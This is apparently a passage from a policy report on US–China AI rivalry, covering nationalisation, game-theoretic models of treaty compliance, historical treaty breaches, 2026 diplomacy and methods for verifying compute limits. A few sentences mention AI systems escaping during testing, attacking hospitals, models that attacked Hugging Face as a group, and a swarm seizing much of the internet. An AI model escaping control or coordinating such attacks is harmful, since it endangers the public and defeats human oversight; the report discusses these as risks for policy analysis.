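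Players generally portrayed companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end. The facilitators found that nationalisation, which they use to include partnerships between governments and companies, was the most effective way to get developers to coordinate, particularly when an international agreement supported it. But the few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly often collapsed because somebody cheated. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

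These results partly support both sides. Government control eased the races within each country, as Aschenbrenner would expect, but it did not stop the race between countries, which ended in cheating or attacks. American partnerships had a further weakness, because the company often kept the final decision about deployment while the state's armed forces protected the company.

The games are much better evidence of what could happen than of how likely it is. The same people designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they had filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, so the responsible Chinese government in many games was largely a Western idea of one. Players who refused to delay risked only a bad ending to a game. The facilitators' rulings also affected the results. An American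 team that wanted to nationalise a company had to pass extra tests representing Congress or the courts, so the finding that nationalisation is harder in the United States was partly built into the game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments study nationalisation early and prepare the legal options, so they do not have to improvise in a crisis. They also suggest considering whether strict regulation should apply to states' own AI research. A government that did only the first would be preparing to take over AI developers without deciding who would then regulate them.

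### How far governments had gone by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government had announced that it was taking over a leading AI company or building its own frontier model to replace the private ones. Some governments do train models, such as the Falcon series from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi, but Falcon is not among the most capable. The leading American and Chinese models still come from companies.

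The largest US government AI program, the Genesis Mission, uses AI to speed up research in other scientific fields. The Department of Energy leads it, and 15 federal agencies take part along with companies and national laboratories. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects. Although the program is meant for scientific research, it could give the government some of the staff and computers it would need for a national AI project later.

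The government has also considered becoming a shareholder in AI companies, as Deutscher (2026) reported in June in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). A stake of that size would not give the government control, but it would give officials a financial reason to want the company to do well, and so a conflict of interest when deciding whether to restrict one of its models.

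In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting the head of the intelligence services in charge suggests that the White House increasingly sees AI as a matter of national security, but a group of senior officials is very different from a government laboratory.

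Officials have been more ready to describe AI development as a race than to nationalize the firms competing in it. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with the statement that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and that the country intends to win.

### Private firms under state direction

A government can direct AI development closely without owning it, and what happened in 2026 was closer to this than to nationalisation. The White House had a say in who received the most powerful American models first and when the public got them. Aschenbrenner expected his government project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with a private arms maker such as Lockheed Martin more than an outright seizure. In China, state bodies have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. These "golden shares" can come with a board seat or other special rights.

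When a government closely directs an AI company, officials who work with the company every week should learn of a danger sooner, and they keep the legal power to stop the company. But they may become less willing to use that power as the company's models become part of their own military and intelligence plans, because stopping the company would mean giving up something the government relies on. In the worst case, the company would keep its commercial reasons to hurry, and the government would sponsor it instead of regulating it.

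A private company can refuse a government contract or sue the government, whereas a laboratory inside the Pentagon could not take its own department to court. Private ownership can therefore protect a check on the government's use of AI. This protection weakens as a company comes to depend on the government for customers, investment, or permission to release its models.

Prosecutors can also charge a contractor for conduct that would be hard to punish in a government department. The contractor Rockwell ran the Department of Energy's Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made parts for nuclear bombs. In 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors brought no charges against the department, which had supervised the work.

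## How can a treaty bind states that nobody can force?

A treaty can hold without an enforcer if each side can detect a breach and respond to it, so that both do better by keeping the treaty than by breaking it. No authority governs both the United States and China, but they will have to deal with each other for decades, so a state that cheats this year may be worse off for it later.

### Repeated play

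In the earlier game, each side scored 3 if both were careful, 1 if both went fast and 5 for going fast alone, so two states playing it once would both go fast. Suppose instead that they play it every year under a treaty to be careful. Each plans to keep the treaty until it finds a breach, then go fast every year after that. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

A state that keeps the treaty scores 3 points a year. A state that breaks it scores 5 a year until its rival finds out, and 1 a year from then on. Cheating therefore gains 2 points a year before discovery and loses 2 points a year afterwards. The losses go on forever, but governments care less about later years, partly because they are impatient and partly because the leader may lose office or the rivalry may end. Let *d* be the weight a state places on next year relative to this year. If *d* is 0.9, a point next year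 counts for 0.9 of a point now, and a point the year after counts for 0.81.

If the rival discovers the breach after *k* rounds, the two choices are worth:

- keeping the treaty: 3/(1 − *d*)
- breaking it: 5(1 − *d^k*)/(1 − *d*) + *d^k*/(1 − *d*)

Keeping the treaty pays when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

*d^k* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The term *d^k* is the fraction of the weight a state gives to the present and future that falls after discovery. A state that cheats gains as much per year before discovery as it loses per year afterwards, so at least half the weight has to fall after discovery to deter cheating.

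| Rounds before discovery (*k*) | Lowest *d* at which the treaty holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

A fairly short-sighted government would keep a treaty if its rival could detect a breach within a year, but only a very patient one would keep it if a breach could stay hidden for twelve years.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon built this delay into a more general model. His "detection lag" is the time before the other state can detect a breach and respond to it. For cooperation to last, the lag multiplied by the rate at which states discount the future must stay below a limit, which depends on how tempting it is to cheat and how bad a breakdown would be. With the scores used here, the limit is about 0.69. A government that learns of a breach at once but argues for three years before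 responding is no better placed than one that takes three years to find out.

The grim trigger is also harsher than most real retaliation. If the injured state caught the cheat after one round but retaliated by going fast for only two rounds, *d* would have to reach 0.62 instead of 0.50. If it retaliated for only one round, no state with *d* below 1 would keep the treaty. But under the grim trigger, one false alarm would end the treaty permanently.

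Patience can also make a treaty harder to negotiate. In Fearon's model, two states hold out for better terms before they start to cooperate. The longer they expect the treaty to last, the more a favourable clause is worth, so patient states bargain harder and take longer to agree. The historical record is less encouraging than the arithmetic. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) point out in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work* that long periods of disarmed peace are rare, even though states deal with one another repeatedly.

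### A breach that brings a lasting lead

The calculation assumes that a state caught cheating falls back to a score of 1 and then races its rival on equal terms. That may be wrong for AI. A state that cheated for a year might keep an advantage after it was caught, because its better models would help it build the next ones.

If the cheat scores *P* a year after discovery, a state does better by keeping the treaty when *d^k* is at least 2/(5 − *P*). With *P* at 2, the requirement rises from 0.5 to 0.67. With *P* at 3, it reaches 1, which no state can meet if it discounts the future. Above 3, a state does better by cheating even if its rival finds out after one round. Patience no longer favors keeping the treaty, because the cheat still has its lead in the long run.

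The treaty could then survive only if the other side discovered the breach before the lead became decisive. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) uses a related model to explain why states sometimes refuse deals that would benefit both. They worry much more about a rival's gains when the rival could later use those gains against them. This supports the earlier point that Mearsheimer's pessimism about cooperation depends on how much harm a single mistake would do.

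Some people think the score of 5 for cheating is far too high. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous to everyone, including the winner, that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to hold back if it were confident the other would too. In the game, going fast alone would then score less than 3. Nobody would gain by cheating, so the treaty would need little enforcement, no matter how long a breach stayed hidden.

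This is a good argument if the leaders on both sides believe it. A president who thinks the country's own engineers can control a superintelligent system will still expect a score of 5, and the other side has to plan for such a president. Agreement about the danger would therefore partly replace an enforcer, but governments do not yet agree.

The leading country might also refuse because it expects to win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the decision to join a treaty as another round of the same game, with players starting from unequal positions. It finds that a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might still prefer a treaty, depending on how much it values winning and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. If the leader still prefers to race, the state that is behind could offer concessions. Fearon's model suggests a limit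 to such concessions, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat later.

### Do treaties change what states do?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, and that only trade and finance treaties consistently succeeded. They found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

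They also compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement.

Detecting a breach changes nothing unless someone responds to it, so the failure of transparency and oversight does not contradict the argument about detection. Trade treaties make responding easy, because a country injured by an illegal tariff can raise one of its own. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* notes that human rights treaties lack this reciprocity, since a government that mistreats its own citizens takes nothing from the other parties. An AI treaty would resemble a trade treaty in this respect, because each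 side could respond to a breach by resuming the race.

The review is weak evidence about a pact between Washington and Beijing. It left out treaties between just two countries, such as the American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles. Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to do better. The link with enforcement may not be causal, since governments that seriously intend to keep a treaty may be the ones willing to accept penalties in it.

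*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the best-known account of why states mostly keep treaties without being forced. Officials have little time to keep reassessing whether each commitment is still worth keeping, so following the rule becomes routine. States also help write the treaties they join and can refuse those that don't suit them, and officials generally feel obliged to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes attribute most failures to comply to vague wording, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances, rather than to a decision to cheat.

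They admit that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general. Measuring this would mean deciding how much credit Iraq should get for respecting the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and weighing that against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They propose that states tend to comply, as a useful assumption rather than a finding.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that a good record of compliance may only show that states choose easy treaties, as a school orchestra makes few mistakes if it avoids difficult music. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because states gain little by cheating on it. In their model of a tariff agreement, the threat of a two-period punishment was enough to support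 a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment could not support a cut of more than about 37%.

Their historical evidence is mixed but mostly supports them. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. When governments tightened world trade rules in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators much harder to block. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required more of its members than most treaties do, and Japan broke it systematically and often secretly. One Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced, which vague treaty wording does not explain.

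Downs and colleagues concede that some demanding arms treaties had no formal provision for enforcement, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system made these treaties look more demanding than they were. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points to their finding that states kept some US–Soviet agreements partly because they expected to be punished for any dramatic breach, whether or not the text mentioned punishment.

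A pause in frontier AI development would be very deep by this definition, because both governments want the technology and their companies are spending heavily to build it. The record of compliance with ordinary treaties is therefore a poor guide to whether states would comply with a pause. Still, Chayes and Chayes point out that a deep treaty can worsen the consequences of an act for the state that commits it, even when no court punishes it. Without the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a new Soviet missile defence would have provoked a limited American response, but building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship.

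### Three treaties that states or companies broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer were all seriously breached. The dates are approximate, and those for the INF Treaty follow the American account.

| Treaty | Breach began | Others had firm evidence | What ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975, when the treaty took effect | 1989 | The Soviet program, officially, in 1992 |
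| INF Treaty | Late 2000s | 2014 or earlier | The treaty, in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol (CFC-11) | 2012–13 | 2018 | Most of the illicit emissions, by 2019 |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. It required little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already given up the American offensive program in 1969. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its own program, partly through Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The Soviet program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

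In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials soon suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a party complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments did not get a detailed account from inside the Soviet weapons program until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain.

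Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately about its biological weapons program because they did not want to upset relations as the Cold War was ending. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down without opening Russia's military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive program. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

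So the convention failed both to detect violations and to respond to them. Equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, so inspectors would have struggled to identify the program even if they had visited occasionally.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each sent inspectors to watch the destruction, visit bases at short notice and keep a permanent post outside one of the other's missile factories. A hidden stock of missiles would have been hard to maintain, and neither side could have won a war with the few it might have concealed.

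The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, because the missiles were gone. By the American account, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile later that decade, and the United States had to rely on its intelligence services to detect the tests. It publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014. Russia denied this, and later said the missile's range was just under the limit. The United States spent several years protesting, sanctioning Russian companies and persuading its allies, while Russia deployed the missile.

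The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned. This was how a player in a repeated game should respond to cheating, but it came late and freed Russia to do openly what it had been doing in secret. The threat to end a treaty deters only a state that still wants the treaty, and Russian leaders had complained since the 2000s that this one barred them from building missiles that neighbours such as China were building. American officials had the same complaint about China.

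The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Production of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, should have stopped worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012. Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the chemical, and in 2019 another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

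The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed stocks and punished producers. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. No state imposed trade sanctions on China.

This breach stayed hidden for about as long as the Russian missile tests did before the public accusation, so faster detection does not explain the better result. The Chinese government had far less reason to defend the activity than Russia had to defend its tests. The offenders were mostly small companies saving money on an ingredient, China had accepted payments from the protocol's fund to stop using it, and foreign scientists could keep measuring the air without China's permission. No outside body could have forced Beijing to act. The treaty held because Beijing chose to use its authority over the companies.

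Downs and colleagues considered the Montreal Protocol shallow because governments had made most of the early cuts before ratifying it. Their argument is less persuasive for the later phase-outs, which covered many more chemicals and included developing countries that would probably have kept using them. The parties made these deeper commitments workable by funding poorer members and restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

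### US–Russian nuclear limits since February 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had restricted each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024, but without inspections it could not be sure.

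President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) on the Russian state news site Vesti. The United States was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those six months ended in August.

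Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but their statement does not limit any country's weapons.

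Both countries can load stored warheads onto missiles they already have, so either could respond to a build-up by the other without designing new weapons. This gives each a reason for caution even without a treaty. But each now has to guess more about what the other has deployed, and a government that guesses too high may deploy more weapons itself and lead the other to do the same.

### When a treaty can replace an enforcer

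Nuclear treaties lasted as long as they did partly because a small breach achieved little. If Russia had secretly deployed fifty extra warheads, the United States would still have had more than a thousand of its own and plenty of time to respond. Breaches were also easier to detect, because inspectors can count missile silos more easily than they can find a weapons program inside a vaccine plant. When cheating was easy to hide, as with biological weapons, the treaty mainly restrained states that had already decided to stop. Good evidence of a breach did not save the INF Treaty once a party no longer wanted it.

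A treaty can bind a state without an enforcer if the other parties can discover a breach before it brings a lasting advantage, are willing to respond in time, and can take away something the violator still values. The parties do not need to trust one another, but these conditions must last, and technology can remove them even while everyone complies.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem by modeling a pause in frontier AI development. The leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the start of the agreement, but only 5.74 months if it cheated after two years.

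The leader has to notice and respond within that time. As that time shrinks, both countries need more monitoring to deter a breach, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of them. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If the countries also carried out matching, verified safety research, the agreement could last 25.5 months. It could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much.

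These figures come from an invented scenario, and when the agreement fails depends on how much each country is assumed to value winning and avoiding catastrophe. The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. The effect is a serious problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, whose five-year pause is longer than any of the periods in Gan's examples. Because growing computing power shortens the time to respond, a treaty that also limited new chips would last longer than one that only stopped the training of better models.

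Closer rivals would have even less time. If the follower matched the leader's computing power but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring a breach would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States might be more willing to sign a treaty with China if China had nearly caught up, because the United States would be giving up a smaller lead, but that treaty would be harder to keep.

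## What have states agreed about AI, and could a stronger pact be checked?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI regularly and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit what either builds. Several people have proposed pacts that would set limits. Under such a pact, each side would need a way to verify that the other was complying, and to do so quickly, because a breach does less harm the sooner the other side discovers it. Inspectors could probably detect a very large training run in 2026. A small hidden site would be much harder to find, and it becomes more dangerous every year as AI needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability.

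### The September summit

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned before the Washington summit as the first on AI under Trump.

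Those talks took place the weekend before Xi arrived, as part of trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the consultations candid and constructive. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

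Xi and Trump wanted different things. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, by China's account, Xi told Trump their countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Trump as resisting curbs on the technology.

Both governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text calls it AI.

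Neither government explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

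Some people compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline doesn't restrain either government, but it can prevent a mistake. If an American company's model escaped during a test and attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might think the US government was responsible. A prompt message from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if Washington knew about the escape.

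The summit also touched on military communication, and China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In September they had only agreed to sign it, and it was not specifically about AI.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

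### What happened in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go further than a hotline, because each side would learn something about how the other decides that a model is safe.

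Xi and Trump met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that AI had harmful elements needing careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry said Trump had also called for cooperation, but that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

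Xi had also called for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July, but this is weak evidence that China wants a treaty while the United States does not. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that would slow the leader. Xi did not publicly offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, and he has not had to give anything up for his position so far.

The most specific claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent alone. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him wording this differently at different points. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said both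 sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last would allow that if a person had ordered the operation. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no agreement on military AI, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Biden and Xi set a firmer precedent in November 2024 by affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower and much clearer commitment.

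Even if signed, Bessent's agreement would restrict how armies use AI, not how fast anyone develops it. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a small software change is usually enough to let a system that waits for human approval act without it.

### Miami and Manchester

Trump and Xi will probably meet for a fourth time in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami. The tariff truce is likely to take up much of their meeting. The G20 is unlikely to produce rules on AI, because the United States has asked it not to govern the technology. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said in July that the United States had hollowed out the group's agenda.

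On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan. When Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, he will seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

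In November 2023 Britain persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to endorse the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm but imposed no duties. The Compact's disclosure and independent checks could go further if governments accepted them as obligations. But Burnham has published no treaty text and would need the agreement of an American administration that rejects global rules.

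As of early December 2026, the agreements and proposals stood as follows:

| Item | Who has announced it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Both governments | A definition of an incident; a public procedure for alerts |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Both governments | Any commitment to limit development |
| Memorandum on military crises | China said both sides had agreed to sign | A signature, when China announced it |
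| Humans involved in major military action | Bessent | A published text; an agreed meaning of "major" |
| Manchester Compact | Britain, as a proposal | A text and other countries' agreement |

### Three proposals for something stronger

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an immediate slowdown because even people who doubt that the danger is close can want that option.

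Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, assessed the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up gains in AI's abilities.

Amodei is more worried. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. And the models that attacked Hugging Face acted as a determined group, which Amodei fears a more capable swarm could repeat within 6 to 12 months by taking over much of the internet. The essay proposes three steps:

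1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, as Amodei's November outline would later require by law, and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

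A company can take the first step alone, and a government could compel the company's competitors to follow. The second needs government help, partly because competitors that agree to hold back a product may break competition law. But no government can order China to take the third. Amodei says the steps need not come in strict order and that some may be much harder than others.

The first step could help with the third, because evaluators who have learned to check an American company's training would know what inspectors should look for at a Chinese one. But the Chinese government would be unlikely to rely on evaluators whom Anthropic had invited, so an international pact would need inspectors acceptable to both sides.

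A draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, starts from the third step. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue. Published in November 2025, the draft has these main terms:

- No member may allow a training run of more than 10^24 operations. (An operation here is a single addition or multiplication.) Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 are legal, but developers have to declare them and accept monitoring.
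- Owners must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into registered facilities that inspectors can monitor.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, such as work on much more efficient training.
- Members may take protective action against a state that goes ahead anyway.

An H100 does about 4×10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would take nearly five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. A group of chips small enough to escape registration is therefore too slow to matter much on its own. The limit is severe because leading developers passed it years ago. People could keep using existing models but could not train a new one of similar size.

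The treaty's drafters do not expect governments to adopt it soon, and they suggest reaching it in stages. They admit that it would mean giving up some benefits of AI, surrendering the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. The treaty's last term relies on threats from other states rather than a court.

### Counting chips

Large AI models need many specialised chips, which gives inspectors something physical to count. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory the chips require.

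Inspectors would record each chip's serial number at the factory, trace the chip to its first owner and require a report whenever it moved or broke. They could then visit data centres and check a random sample of the registered chips. If an owner had secretly removed 1% of its registered chips, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Sampling does not reveal chips that nobody registered. Companies have been selling powerful AI chips for years, and smugglers have taken some of them to China, so inspectors would have to reconstruct past sales. Nuclear inspectors did similar work in the early 1990s, when they used the operating records of South Africa's enrichment plants to check whether the country had declared all the uranium it had made for bombs. But if a country owned two million AI chips, even a count that was 99.5% complete would miss 10,000.

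### Inspecting data centres

The next step is to look for places where large groups of chips could be running. Satellites can see big data centres under construction, along with their power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 500,000 modern chips uses about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and no government could plausibly hide it for long. A site with 10,000 chips uses about 20 megawatts and could pass for a factory or an ordinary data centre.

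Inspectors at a data centre would check the chips against the register and examine the cables between them. Chips that train one large model together constantly exchange data, so they usually need very fast connections. Slower connections between small groups of chips would make a big training run much less efficient, but the data centre could still be used to answer users' questions. A treaty could therefore restrict the connections as well as the chips.

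Inspectors also need the right to visit sites that a government has not declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a bomb elsewhere, sometimes in other buildings at the same complex.

### Checking what the chips computed

A registered data centre might break the treaty too, by training a forbidden model while claiming to serve customers. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

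1. During training, each chip occasionally records a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. The developer later gives inspectors a full record of the training run, including its data, program and saved copies of the model.
3. Inspectors check that the recorded fingerprints match those saved copies.
4. They choose parts of the run at random, repeat them on computers they trust, and see whether they get nearly the same result.

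To lie about the run, a developer would have to invent a false one that matched all the fingerprints, which should be much harder than hiding a line in a spreadsheet. Inspectors would not have to repeat the whole run, so the check could take fairly little computing power.

Checking the record is difficult because it contains what a company or army most wants to keep secret. The two sides could jointly build a sealed computer centre that repeats the chosen parts and releases only a yes or no. Each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment. Existing chips are also not built to keep fingerprints that their owner cannot alter, so inspectors would need new chips or separate monitoring devices attached to old ones.

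*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining such methods. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices, and three depend on people. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but warn that many of the tools do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attacker.

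### Whistleblowers

A secret project needs engineers, builders, electricians and managers, and any of them might reveal it. A treaty could require members to protect people who report a breach, let inspectors interview staff in private, and offer informants money and a home abroad. Informants can expose a breach where other methods fail, as Pasechnik's defection from the Soviet biological weapons program showed.

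But Pasechnik defected about fourteen years after the Soviet breach began. An authoritarian government can watch its scientists and threaten their families, and democracies punish people who leak military secrets. AI may also leave fewer potential informants by doing more of the work itself, so that a project employs, say, thirty trusted people instead of three thousand.

### How long would a hidden run take?

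The length of a training run is the number of operations it requires divided by the number of useful operations its chips together do per second. A run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 H100s, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations per second, takes 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years for the same run.

Those figures fit 2024 better than late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations in 2025, and that the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would now take roughly 4×10^27 operations, although companies rarely publish the actual figure. Nvidia's newer B200 chip delivers about 9×10^14 useful operations a second if training uses 40% of its peak speed.

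| Size of run | Chips | Useful operations per chip per second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 4×10^14 | 290 days |
| 10^27 | 10,000 | 4×10^14 | 8 years |
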